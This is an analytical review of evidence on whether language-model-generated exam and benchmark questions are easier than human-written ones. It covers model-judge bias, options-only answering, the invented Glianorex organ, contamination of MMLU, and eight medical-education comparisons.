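Some developers also use language models' ratings as evidence that generated questions are good. *CHIMERA* reports that two models scored generated problems higher than those of Humanity's Last Exam. Each model saw 200 sets of three problems, one from the exam, one by GPT-5 and one by Gemini 3 Pro. It ranked the problems in each set for clarity, sound wording and depth of reasoning, with 3 points for the best and 1 for the worst.

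| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

An average of 1.14 means o4-mini put the human-written problem last in at least 86% of the sets. But the comparison was uneven, because CHIMERA keeps a GPT-5 problem only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini approve it. So o4-mini, one of the judges, had already approved every GPT-5 problem it ranked.

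The developers chose judges that had not written any of the problems, but each judge comes from the same company as one of the models that had. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from a related generator. Its bias score averaged 23.6% when judge and generator were the same model, 8.9% for models in the same series and 2.8% for different series in one family. Bias towards a judge's own family explains little of CHIMERA's result, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also preferred GPT-5's problems to Gemini 3 Pro's. A general bias towards model-written text could explain it, since both judges ranked the human-written problems last.

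CHIMERA's own test results show that such ratings can differ widely from actual difficulty. A small Qwen model solved 37.5% of CHIMERA's problems but only 7.3% of the text-only problems in Humanity's Last Exam, which the judges rated lowest. The comparison is rough because the exam covers more subjects.

*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) relies more heavily on model ratings. Gemini 3 Flash wrote its 2,703 questions about microscope images from physics papers. Four models from different developers then rated 200 of them from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, quality of the options, correctness of the key and overall quality. The paper reports an average of 4.08 and calls this strong evidence of near-expert quality, but the four averages in its table (3.86, 4.10, 4.47 and 4.71) have a mean of 4.29.

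Neither figure shows how many questions are faulty. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the answer keys an average of 4.12. If it gave every sound key a 5 and every wrong one a 1, 22% of the keys are wrong, but if it gave nearly all of them a 4, there may be no wrong keys. Xiao and colleagues also did not compare the questions with human-written ones or plant faulty questions to test whether the raters would detect them.

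The harshest rater, GPT-5.5, also had the lowest benchmark score of the models listed. Xiao and colleagues suggest that it has become more cautious. It may also have found real errors, in which case some of its correct answers were marked wrong. To find out, someone who knows microscopy would have to check the questions where GPT-5.5's answers differ from the answer key.

The case for model judges rests mainly on cost. Xiao and colleagues note that doctoral-level questions are expensive to write by hand in large numbers. CHIMERA's developers argue that few people can check problems at this level, and that those who can are slow and not always reliable. They spent about $2,000 on API calls to write and verify 9,225 problems, or roughly 22 cents each. They concede that model judges may share the generators' biases or miss subtle flaws. Because CHIMERA is a training set, its developers have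 better evidence than ratings, since a small model trained on it improved on several other benchmarks. Benchmark developers can't fall back on such evidence, because a wrong answer in the key directly produces a wrong score.

Expert review and test results can each reveal faults that the other misses, as IndustrialKnowEval shows. Human reviewers removed 2,222 of the 45,504 questions left after automatic checks, or about 5%. When 18 models answered the remaining questions, at least 12 of them chose the same answer, one the key marks as wrong, on 6.8% of the machine-marked items. Some of these answers will be common misconceptions and others will reflect errors in the key, so these items are the obvious ones for experts to recheck. One question that passed review asks which threats to mine safety a certain kind of analysis identified. The answer depends on the results of one study, and 14 of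 the 18 models got it wrong.

Test results also measure a question's discrimination, which a rating can only estimate. In BenchBench, models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write questions with lower discrimination, even after the faulty ones were removed. The correlation was −0.62, but with only six question writers this could be due to chance.

### Gaps shared by models from every developer

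Self-bias can't explain a large gap that appears in every developer's models, unless each developer had a model that helped write the questions. Even then, the effect would be small because each model would have written only some of them. In Quantum-Audit, the model with the largest gap was a Llama model, which did not help write the questions. Self-bias matters more when one model writes the whole benchmark and its score is close to a rival's.

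Language models may all find model-written questions easier than people do, because they learn from much the same text and some learn from each other's output. They may also share mistakes with the model that wrote the answer key. Suppose 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and on those questions 60% of models give the key's wrong answer while only 20% give the right one. The errors would then raise the average score by 2 points. Yuan and colleagues' formula would miss both effects, because the reference models would gain as much as the model under test.

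Changing the writer can shift the difficulty for all models without favouring the writer. In *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), GPT 5.3 rewrote patient records originally written by Kimi 2.5, keeping the medical facts and correct answers the same. Every model, including GPT, then scored 0.06 to 0.14 lower at finding information in the records. Comparing models can't show whether such a shift comes from clearer writing or from a familiarity that only models have, but testing people on both versions could.

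## Medical questions about an invented organ, and exam questions reworded

Two experiments were designed to separate what a model knows from how a question is written. In the first, models answered multiple-choice questions about an organ that does not exist and got about 64% right, although they had no real facts about it to draw on. In the second, a language model reworded exam questions about real facts, and the tested models scored 7 points lower on average. A third kind of test, which can be used with any multiple-choice set, shows models only the options. In the closest comparison so far, models picked the right answer more often from generated options than from human-written ones.

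### The Glianorex

For *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?* (2025), Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues had a physician invent an organ called the Glianorex. The physician wrote a short overview of its discovery, anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this overview into a textbook of about 35,000 words, one subsection at a time. Each model then wrote four-option questions from its own textbook, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The researchers prompted the models for very complicated questions that need several steps of reasoning. GPT-4 Turbo produced 264 questions and Claude 224, and the same models translated them into French.

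Fourteen models answered the questions without seeing the textbooks and averaged 63.8% overall, with 65.7% in English and 61.8% in French. Random guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best, scoring 69% to 74% depending on the language and the question writer. Even Mistral 7B, a small and weak model, scored between 50% and 59%.

Two physicians who had recently taken at least part of the licensing exam each scored 27% on 100 of the English questions. The margin of error is about 9 points, so both scores are consistent with guessing and far below the models' scores. The physicians also rated the quality of the questions' English, giving averages of 6.94 and 6.86 out of 7, but these ratings don't show that the options were free of clues.

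One of GPT-4 Turbo's questions describes a 45-year-old man who works nights, exercises little, eats mostly processed food and often drinks alcohol. He is in hospital with mood swings and tremors, and "Emotional Intensity Disease" runs in his family. The question asks for the best combination of assessments and treatments. All four options include a biochemical marker test but differ in what they add to it.

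| Option | What it adds to the marker test |
|---|---|
| A | A diet rich in "Omega-stabilin", no alcohol and a "CSRS" evaluation |
| B | A protein test and surgery |
| C (key) | "Nutrilyte Complex" supplements, an exercise plan, no alcohol, realigning his body clock and stress management |
| D | A gut assessment and "Neurexin transplantation" |

Several clues point to option C, and none requires knowing what the Glianorex does. C matches the details of the case, with supplements for the poor diet, exercise for the inactivity and a body-clock plan for the night shifts. Surgery and a transplant look drastic for a man who has not yet had any tests. Even without the question, C stands out as the longest and most complete option. A and C also both include giving up alcohol, which suggests that the right answer does too.

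To test how well a model could answer from the options alone, Griot and colleagues ran a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, with and without the question text. It scored 70.1% with the full question and 46.5% with only the options, so it kept nearly half of its 45-point margin over chance without seeing the question. Asking the model to reason step by step changed each score by a point or less.

In its written reasoning, the model sometimes made up facts about the organ or assumed that the organ's diseases behave like real autoimmune diseases, and both often led to a wrong answer. It also used exam technique, such as preferring very specific options or the one that looked most carefully "constructed". The options it chose were not significantly longer than the others, so despite the example above, length seems to matter less here than it might have in Ermilov's petroleum questions.

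Self-bias doesn't explain the scores. In English, GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on its own questions and 69% on Claude's, although the fourteen models on average scored slightly higher on GPT-4 Turbo's questions than on Claude's.

The experiment shows that a model can score well over half on a generated multiple-choice set without any knowledge of its subject. But 64% is probably too high an estimate of what such a model would score on ordinary generated benchmarks, because models also invented most of the facts in this one. A model inventing details about an organ tends to choose plausible ones, which another model can then guess. Real research findings are often less predictable, so Quantum-Audit's extracted questions, for example, are probably harder to guess. Gemma-2-2b-it scored only 57.6% on them, even though it presumably knows some quantum computing, but its score may also be lower because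 it is smaller than any model in the Glianorex test.

Some of the models' success may also come from ordinary medical reasoning. Advising a night-shift worker to adjust his body clock is sensible medicine, and a medical exam may reasonably reward it. The physicians could have used the same reasoning, but they said the invented vocabulary and the many recall questions left them guessing. There were only two physicians, and they might have done better with more time or stronger incentives.

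Models' scores on the Glianorex questions rise with their scores on MedQA, a benchmark of real licensing-exam questions. MedQA scores statistically account for about 60% of the variation in Glianorex scores between models. Griot and colleagues suggest that part of the progress on medical benchmarks therefore comes from better pattern recognition. The correlation could also arise because stronger models are better at both recalling medicine and making inferences about unfamiliar material.

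There is no comparison set of Glianorex questions written by physicians from the same textbooks. If models also scored 64% on those, the multiple-choice format or the predictable facts would explain the score. A much lower score would suggest that experts write options that make the correct answer harder to guess.

### Answering from the options alone

In an options-only test, a model picks an answer without seeing the stem. If the model scores above chance, the options contain some information about which one is correct. The test doesn't need an invented subject, so researchers can run it on both expert-written and generated items.

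Chandak, Goel and colleagues provide the closest comparison of the two kinds in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025). They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen in training.

| Question set | Who wrote the options | Options-only score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | People | 39% | 25% |
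| YourBench's version of MMLU | A language model | 61% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | People, with extra options from a model | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | Experts with help from models | 34% | 10% |

The generated version of MMLU gives away far more answers than the original. Yet in YourBench's own test, models on average scored lower on regenerated MMLU questions than on the originals. A question set can therefore give away more answers and still be harder, for example because it asks about more obscure facts or has more errors in its answer key.

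Training leads a model to use patterns that it might never use in a normal test. The same small model scored 41% on MMLU-Pro's options with training, but only 23% without it. The trained score measures how different the right and wrong options are, while the untrained score more closely reflects what a model gets from the options by default.

*PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) collected 20,785 questions from Iranian exams for doctors seeking specialist training. A model that scored about 82% with the full questions scored 35.6% from the options alone, 11 points above chance. DeepSeek-V3 scored 21 points above chance on the Glianorex. This fits the idea that experts' options give away less about the answer, but the models, languages and facts all differ.

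Even when professional examiners write the options, these can reveal a lot about the answer. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested 11,990 questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal-court judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each set of options in eight random orders, without the question, and picked the right answer 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right in all eight orders, when fewer than one would be expected from guessing.

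Ovcharov then removed every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4%, slightly below chance. GPT-5.6, a stronger model, still answered 51.5% of them correctly without the question. Removing the items that one model can guess therefore doesn't stop a stronger model from guessing many of the rest.

A raw options-only score can also mislead if the model favours one position. Let q be the share of answers a model places in a given position, and k the share of keys in that position. A model that ignores the content of the options would be expected to score

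q_A k_A + q_B k_B + q_C k_C + q_D k_D.

Llama 3.1 8B picked A for 92% of the filtered items, and A was correct for 29% of them. The formula predicts a score of 28.7% from this habit alone, and the model scored 29.2%, so it got almost no useful information from the options. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above the score predicted from its habit, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0 points above, while most of the other models were within about 3 points of their predicted scores.

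One item from the judges' exam asks what a child under 14 may legally do without an adult. The correct option is to carry out "minor" everyday transactions, and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows Ukraine's Civil Code can recognise the right wording without reading the question. The score then reflects legal knowledge, but not necessarily the ability to apply it to the question.

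Options that mean nothing on their own avoid the problem. In 1,655 questions from Swiss university law exams, the options only refer to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% on these without the question and 80.8% with it.

Ovcharov also compared human-written and generated distractors directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new distractors for 113 of the judges' questions, and a second model checked that they were wrong. Sonnet scored 38.1% on the new versions and 27.4% on the originals when given only the options. The difference is in the same direction as in the MMLU comparison, but it could be due to chance with so few items. Sonnet may also have recognised its own distractors, so another model might not do as well on the new versions.

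Replacing the distractors with correct answers from other questions caused the opposite problem. Sonnet's options-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, far below chance. A model could exploit this too, by learning to avoid the option it would otherwise pick.

When a model answers an item correctly without seeing the question, the item isn't always faulty. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options from three benchmarks and examined some of the models' written reasoning. All twelve scored well above chance. On MMLU, six models, not including the strongest such as GPT-5, scored between about 39% and 49%. In their reasoning, models sometimes used shallow clues, such as choosing the only number with a 5 in it. More often they recalled facts about the options, ruled some out or tried to work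 out the missing question. When a model guessed at the MMLU question and then answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 77% of the time, compared with 13% when it answered wrongly. This difference is large, though written reasoning may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer.

The *BenchMarker* audit by Balepur and colleagues therefore counts an item as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options without inferring what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this criterion reduces the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. The share is 12% for both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which suggests that MMLU-Pro's model-written distractors did not make shortcuts much more common.

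### Rewording MMLU questions

The Glianorex questions remove the knowledge and keep the exam style. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tried the reverse with 100 questions from six MMLU subjects. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each. The paraphrased version is worded entirely differently but needs the same knowledge and has the same answer. The indirect version describes the main people or things in the question instead of naming them. In an invented example, a question about the Treaty of Versailles would refer to the 1919 agreement that formally ended the war between Germany and the Allies.

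| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average loss is 5.1 points on the paraphrased questions and 7.0 on the indirect ones. The paraphrases test familiarity better, because an indirect question also requires the reader to work out which treaty it refers to before answering.

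On the indirect versions, scores fell by 19.8 points each in law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history. These drops average 11.5 points, but the table by model implies an average of 7.0. The tables by model and by subject agree on the indirect scores but give different averages for the original questions (61.5% and 66.0%, respectively). If the subject table is right, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini must have averaged about 69% on the originals, well above their printed scores of 58.8% and 52.9%, and lost about 15 points on the indirect versions, much like Llama and Qwen. GPT-4o's apparent gain on its own paraphrases may therefore come from this discrepancy rather than from self-bias.

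The losses of 19.8 points rest on very few questions. The printed percentages fit 16 questions per subject, so the six models gave 96 answers in each, and 19 fewer were correct after the rewording. If GPT-4o's rewording had spoiled three law questions that every model used to get right, that would account for 18 of the 19. Reddy M and Karmakar do not report that anyone checked the new versions. The "ethics" questions come from an MMLU subject called Moral Scenarios, which asks whether the narrators of two short stories do something clearly wrong, so describing an act differently can easily change the right answer.

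The rewording experiment is therefore weak evidence on its own. The large losses of Llama and Qwen could mean that models do better on human-written questions whose wording was in their training data, but they could equally mean that GPT-4o made some questions confusing or harder. Rewording new, unpublished questions in the same way would help to separate these explanations, because their original wording can't have been in the training data.

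### Contamination of public exam questions

Contamination means a benchmark's questions or answers were in the text used to train a model. Developers of closed models do not publish that text, so outsiders have to estimate contamination. Reddy M and Karmakar searched the web for 513 other MMLU questions, nine from each of the 57 subjects. They counted a question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five search results, along with the exact text of the correct answer. By this rule, 13.8% were contaminated.

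They also estimate, without measuring it directly, that contamination adds about 4 points to MMLU scores. They multiplied the models' reported accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 × 0.138 × 0.4 = 0.041). Measuring the effect would mean comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions.

Reddy M and Karmakar argue that the subjects with the largest losses after rewording are also the most contaminated, but their data can't establish this. They excluded the 513 searched questions from the rewording test, so no question has both a contamination result and a rewording result. They cite contamination in MMLU's separate philosophy and moral disputes sections as evidence for ethics, and contamination in accounting as evidence for law.

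In another test, Reddy M and Karmakar hid either a wrong option or one word of the question and asked the models to fill the gap. They flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised on average, but a model can often work out a missing word from context. DeepSeek-R1 never filled a gap exactly in 513 attempts at either task, while the other models got the missing word right at least half the time. Reddy M and Karmakar see DeepSeek-R1's result as a special form of memorisation. A fault in reading the model's output is a simpler explanation, and would also explain why such a capable model scored only 29.2% on the original MMLU questions.

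Probably much more than 13.8% of MMLU is online. The *BenchMarker* audit, which used Google searches and GPT-5, found exact or nearly exact copies of 45% of its MMLU sample. Balepur and colleagues also tested Tavily, the search service behind the 13.8% figure. Judgements based on Tavily agreed with human checks only 58% of the time, compared with 71% for Google and 54% for calling every question contaminated.

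Ten models in the audit averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others. This is more direct evidence that models can score higher on public, human-written questions because they have seen them before. It is not conclusive, because questions that many websites copy may also cover better-known facts. In eight of the audit's twelve benchmarks, models did no better on the questions found online.

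Questions from real exams were more likely to be online than those from other sources, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. Newly generated questions have not had time to spread online, but the papers they come from may already be in a model's training text, so their phrasing can still be familiar. Familiarity may therefore raise scores on both old expert-written sets and new generated ones.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain the options-only results on the Ukrainian judges' exam. Ovcharov hid one distractor from each question and asked models to reproduce it. This is harder than filling in a missing word because the examiners invented the distractors. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording 8.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the questions. But they were no better at answering those questions from the options alone than the others.

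A human-written exam can also overstate models' ability without much contamination. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, changed the format of about 26,000 exam questions. Some became open-ended, some had the right option replaced with "none of the answers is correct", and some required the model to list every correct statement or answer. The best model's score fell by 31 points in Polish and 28.4 in English, although the researchers found little evidence of contamination.

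Much of that loss is expected, because answers in the new formats are harder to guess. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time. If a model must instead pick every correct statement out of five and no others, there are 31 possible answers, and a random guess is right about 3% of the time. The new formats may also require more knowledge, since judging every statement is harder than finding the one best option. Even so, the best model's score fell with the change of format by more than twice the 12-point gap between Quantum-Audit's expert-written and extracted halves.

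## Medical students and doctors answering both kinds of question

AI benchmarks rarely give both kinds of question to people, and Quantum-Audit did not report separate scores for the two kinds in its 30-question survey. Medical schools make the comparison fairly often, because they need new exam questions every year and want to know whether a language model can write them. In six of the eight comparisons below, people did better on the generated questions, by 2 to 29 percentage points. Human editing and the choice of human author may each explain some of the variation. These results are weak evidence of how hard either set would be for a language model.

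### Eight comparisons

Three of the eight involved real exams. In *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (2025), Law, So and colleagues gave a mock exam written by GPT-4o to doctors hoping to train in emergency medicine in Hong Kong. Three weeks later, the doctors sat the real exam, prepared by a panel of 26 specialists. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (2026), Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues added 12 generated items to Switzerland's national exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. In *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* (2026), Hölzing, Meynhardt and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model on lecture slides and old exam questions, then had it write half of a 30-question student exam in Würzburg.

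The other five used practice tests. Three of them took a list of topics and had a person and a model each write one item per topic:

- Linde, Fichter and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties and detectability of GPT-4o–generated multiple-choice questions*, on medical imaging and radiotherapy in Cologne
- Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, in Singapore
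- Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, on neurophysiology in Bonn

The last two did not pair their topics. *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* (Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli, 2026) tested Australian students. *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (Ahmed, Kerr and O’Malley, 2025) tested first- and second-year students on a Scottish graduate-entry course. The averages for the Scottish test come from a meta-analysis, *Quality of AI vs human-generated single best answer questions* (Shabbir, Bandy and colleagues, 2026).

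In the table, each pair of figures gives the generated items first and the human-written ones second. A higher difficulty index means easier items.

| Study | Who answered | Items | Generator | Checking and editing of generated items | Difficulty index | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | 24 doctors | 100 / 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o revised them from experts' comments | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
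| Anschuetz and colleagues | 304 doctors | 12 / 14 new | GPT-4o | Experts screened and revised them, then a board chose | 0.85 / 0.74 | Junior 0.24 / 0.19, senior 0.15 / 0.15 |
| Hölzing and colleagues | 157 students | 15 / 14 | GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 (the paper gives both) | A specialist in medical education reviewed them | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.09 |
| Linde and colleagues | 82 students, 46 doctors | 24 / 24 | GPT-4o | Experts screened them and corrected a few | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.27 |
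| Sze and colleagues | 73 doctors | 30 / 30 | ChatGPT-5.1 | Educators edited them | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.09 / 0.18 |
| Laupichler and colleagues | 145 students | 20 / 20 | GPT-4o | An expert checked them but changed nothing | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.30 |
| Knight and colleagues | 159 students | 25 / 25 | Microsoft Copilot | An examiner selected them and corrected spelling and grammar | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.19 / 0.29 |
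| Ahmed and colleagues | 142 students | 50 / 50 | GPT-4 | Experts screened them and made minor edits | 0.70 / 0.64 | 0.24 / 0.28 |

Discrimination can be compared only within a row, because some teams calculated it as the strongest students' success rate on an item minus the weakest students', while others correlated success on the item with the total score.

### Where the generated questions were easier

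The Hong Kong study has the most items, so its 9-point gap (95% interval 3 to 15 points) is among the better established. The order of the two exams probably didn't cause the gap, because the doctors scored lower on the human-written exam even though they had three more weeks to study for it and more reason to try hard.

Six reviewers also sorted the Hong Kong questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which here ranks mental tasks in four levels: remembering, understanding, applying and analysing. They put 84 of the 100 generated questions in the lowest two levels, compared with 56 of the human ones. But the reviewers knew which questions were generated, and nobody had asked GPT-4o for higher-level questions. *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, a study of questions on root-canal dentistry, let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose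 the format, and 23 of its 30 generated items were at the level of applying or analysing. The lower-level questions in Hong Kong may therefore reflect an older model and its prompt.

It matters whether reviewers know who wrote a question, because people judge questions partly by their supposed author. To measure this in the Bonn test, Laupichler and colleagues told students that one block of questions came from a medical educator and the other from ChatGPT, though each block contained equal numbers from both. Students rated the wording of questions labelled as ChatGPT's lower, regardless of who had written them. The effect was small in practice, with average wording ratings between 5.4 and 5.8 out of 7 for every combination of label and author.

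The same study has by far the largest difference in difficulty. Both sets of questions covered the same 20 topics, but students got 77% of the generated questions right and 48% of the human ones, a gap of 1.29 in log-odds, which is larger than for any model in Quantum-Audit. Laupichler and colleagues suggest that their list of topics was so broad that GPT-4o wrote general questions, while the human writer's questions drew on several topics at once. The prompt may also have been pitched at a lower level. But one neurophysiologist wrote all 20 human questions, so the gap could also reflect that person's preference for hard questions. The generated questions still separated strong students from weak ones as well as the human ones did.

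In an earlier experiment, also in neurophysiology, the same team used the weaker ChatGPT-3.5 and found a gap of only 7 points (0.69 against 0.62). A stronger model therefore doesn't necessarily write questions closer in difficulty to those written by people.

Thorough review did not make the generated questions in the Swiss exam as hard as the expert-written ones. An initial screening cut 90 generated drafts to 45. A board of specialists, who did not know which items were generated, approved 23 of these, and the exam committee used 12. The board also approved 15 of the experts' 25 new questions. Candidates got 85% of the generated questions right, compared with 74% of the new expert questions and 69% of older questions from the exam's item bank. Anschuetz and colleagues suspect that the review contributed to this gap, because reviewers may have preferred to drop generated questions that seemed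 complex or ambiguous. However, the initial screening also rejected 27 drafts as too simple, which would have made the remaining set harder.

The Swiss study also gives some support to the weak-distractor explanation of Quantum-Audit's gap. In 6 of the 11 generated single-answer questions, no distractor was chosen by at least 5% of the senior candidates, compared with 2 of the 11 new expert questions. But this partly follows from the high scores. If 90% of candidates answer a five-option question correctly, the four distractors average only 2.5% each. Candidates may have avoided the distractors because they were implausible or because the fact being tested was well known.

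The Swiss study had 304 candidates but only 12 generated questions, so its result is imprecise. In the other studies, the standard deviation of item difficulty is typically about 20 points. If the Swiss items vary as much, the 11-point gap between the generated and new expert questions has a 95% margin of about 16 points either way. The 15-point gap from the item bank is more certain, with a margin of about 12 points, but the bank is an unusual comparison because its questions had already been used in at least one exam and the examiners chose them partly for their difficulty.

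### Where the generated questions were as hard or harder

In Cologne, students and doctors scored about the same on both sets of questions and did no better than chance at guessing which were generated. This is good evidence that edited GPT-4o questions can pass for human-written ones. It is weaker evidence that they are equally hard, because the 95% interval calculated from the published averages and spreads runs from scores about 10 points lower on the generated questions to about 15 points higher. That range includes the Hong Kong result.

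In Singapore, doctors averaged 19.1 out of 30 on the generated questions and 21.1 on the educators'. Sze and colleagues tested this difference in two ways. Comparing each doctor's two scores gives P < .001, which indicates that another group of similar doctors would probably also do worse on these 30 generated questions. Comparing the two groups of questions gives P = .29, which indicates that another 30 questions made the same way might not be harder at all. Someone choosing a method for writing a benchmark needs the second result.

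The generated questions were harder, but their discrimination was half that of the educators' questions, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On six of the 30 generated questions and three of the educators' questions, doctors who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to be wrong. That can happen when the answer key is wrong, or when a strong candidate sees a good case for a second option. The editors had checked for both problems. They had also reviewed the distractors for realistic misconceptions, but 17 of the 30 generated questions still had at least three distractors that hardly anyone chose. Even so, the doctors rated the two sets about equally clear.

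Weak discrimination also makes a test less reliable. KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently a test's items rank the people who take it, was 0.38 for the generated set and 0.60 for the educators' set. Sze and colleagues estimate that a test would need 116 questions like the generated ones to reach 0.70, or 48 like the educators'.

Low reliability affects how to read the correlation between people's scores on the two sets. It was 0.49 in Singapore and 0.45 in Hong Kong, which might suggest that the generated questions measure a different construct. But two short, noisy tests can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing. The usual correction, from Charles Spearman, divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

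- Singapore: 0.49 / √(0.38 × 0.60) = 1.03
- Hong Kong: 0.45 / √(0.75 × 0.83) = 0.57

A true correlation can't exceed 1, so the Singapore figure means only that the two sets may well measure the same knowledge, each with a lot of noise. The Hong Kong figure is lower, perhaps because some doctors studied more than others between the two exams. It is also very uncertain. With 24 doctors, the 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.72.

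The Würzburg exam was too easy to show much about either set of questions. More than 90% of students got 9 of the 14 faculty questions right, and neither set separated strong students from weak ones. Hölzing and colleagues also excluded one faculty question for its strongly negative discrimination, but kept three generated questions with slightly negative values. The exclusion may have made the faculty set look slightly better.

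In a paediatrics study, Copilot wrote 120 questions from prompts of about a sentence, and an examiner picked 25 for accuracy and coverage rather than quality. The generated questions had lower discrimination than the human ones (0.19 against 0.29, P = .03), and three of them had negative discrimination, while none of the human ones did. The 7-point gap in difficulty was not significant. The paper gives the human questions' difficulty index as 0.59 in the text and 0.56 in a table, but the gap is not significant with either figure.

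### Do topic matching and editing explain the differences?

Topic matching doesn't explain why the results differ, since the three studies that matched topics found the generated questions 29 points easier, 2 points easier and 6 or 7 points harder. A topic such as "muscle reflexes" still leaves the author free to ask for a definition or pose a difficult case. Matching does remove one source of difference, because models that aren't given topics tend to return to familiar ones. GPT-4o's first 45 gynaecology questions covered many topics but not all the ones the Swiss team wanted, and it could not produce any usable questions on sexual medicine.

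The amount of editing fits the results somewhat better. The largest gap comes from Bonn, where nobody changed the generated questions. In Cologne and Singapore, where experts matched the topics and edited or corrected questions, the generated questions were about as hard as the human ones or harder. But the pattern depends heavily on Bonn. The barely edited paediatrics questions were only 7 points easier than the human ones, while the Swiss questions were 11 points easier after several rounds of review.

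The editors' criteria probably also matter. Checking that the answer key is correct won't make an easy question harder. In the Scottish study, the experts rejected 31% of GPT-4's 220 drafts. Some were too simple, such as one about a tired, pale patient with low haemoglobin, where the answer was anaemia. Others went beyond what the students had been taught. Removing the overly simple questions makes a set harder, but removing the overly advanced ones makes it easier, so the overall effect of screening is hard to predict.

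Differences between the people who wrote the questions may matter more than either factor. Across the eight studies, the average difficulty index ranges from 0.48 to 0.81 for the human-written sets, but only from 0.64 to 0.85 for the generated sets. The students, doctors and subjects also differ, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the generated questions in Bonn were about as easy as GPT-4o's in Hong Kong, while the human-written set in Bonn was unusual.

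Eight studies of this size can't settle the matter. If item difficulty has a standard deviation of 20 points, comparing 25 questions of each kind gives a 95% margin of about 11 points. Reliably detecting a 5-point gap would take about 250 of each. None of the eight studies gave people the same drafts before and after editing, which would directly measure the effect of editing. The studies also differ in generator, prompt, subject and test-takers all at once. They tentatively suggest that generated medical questions tend to be somewhat easier for people, and that careful editing may remove the difference.

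### What the reviews found

Three reviews from 2026 pool studies of this kind. Shabbir and colleagues combined four studies: the Hong Kong and Scottish ones, the earlier one from Bonn, and one from India. The generated questions were easier, by 0.54 standard deviations (95% interval 0.17 to 0.91), and discriminated less well, by 0.70 standard deviations (0.08 to 1.33). These are standard deviations across questions, so 0.54 is roughly 10 points on the difficulty index.

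The Indian study raises that average considerably. Its gap was 13 points, not much more than Hong Kong's 9, but its questions varied only about half as much in difficulty, so each point counts for nearly twice as many standard deviations. The other three studies average about 0.37 standard deviations, or 6 to 9 points each. Shabbir and colleagues also pool difficulty and discrimination into one figure, which is close to zero but means little because differences in opposite directions cancel out.

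They rate the research quality of the four studies at 13 or 14 out of 18, which they describe as moderate or moderate to high. The score measures how well researchers designed and ran each study. It doesn't measure confidence in the pooled result, and results varied widely between studies, especially for discrimination.

Riehm, Nanji and colleagues (2026), in *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions*, rated their confidence in the evidence for every outcome as very low, the bottom of the standard GRADE scale. They found 15 studies up to November 2024, only five of which compared generated questions with human-written ones. In three studies of ChatGPT-3.5, generated questions were easier by an average of 5.9 points, but the interval runs from 8.5 points harder to 20.2 points easier. Their finding that GPT-4's questions are similar in quality to human-written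 ones is based on experts' ratings of relevance, clarity and distractors. They found no study that gave students both kinds of question when the model was GPT-4.

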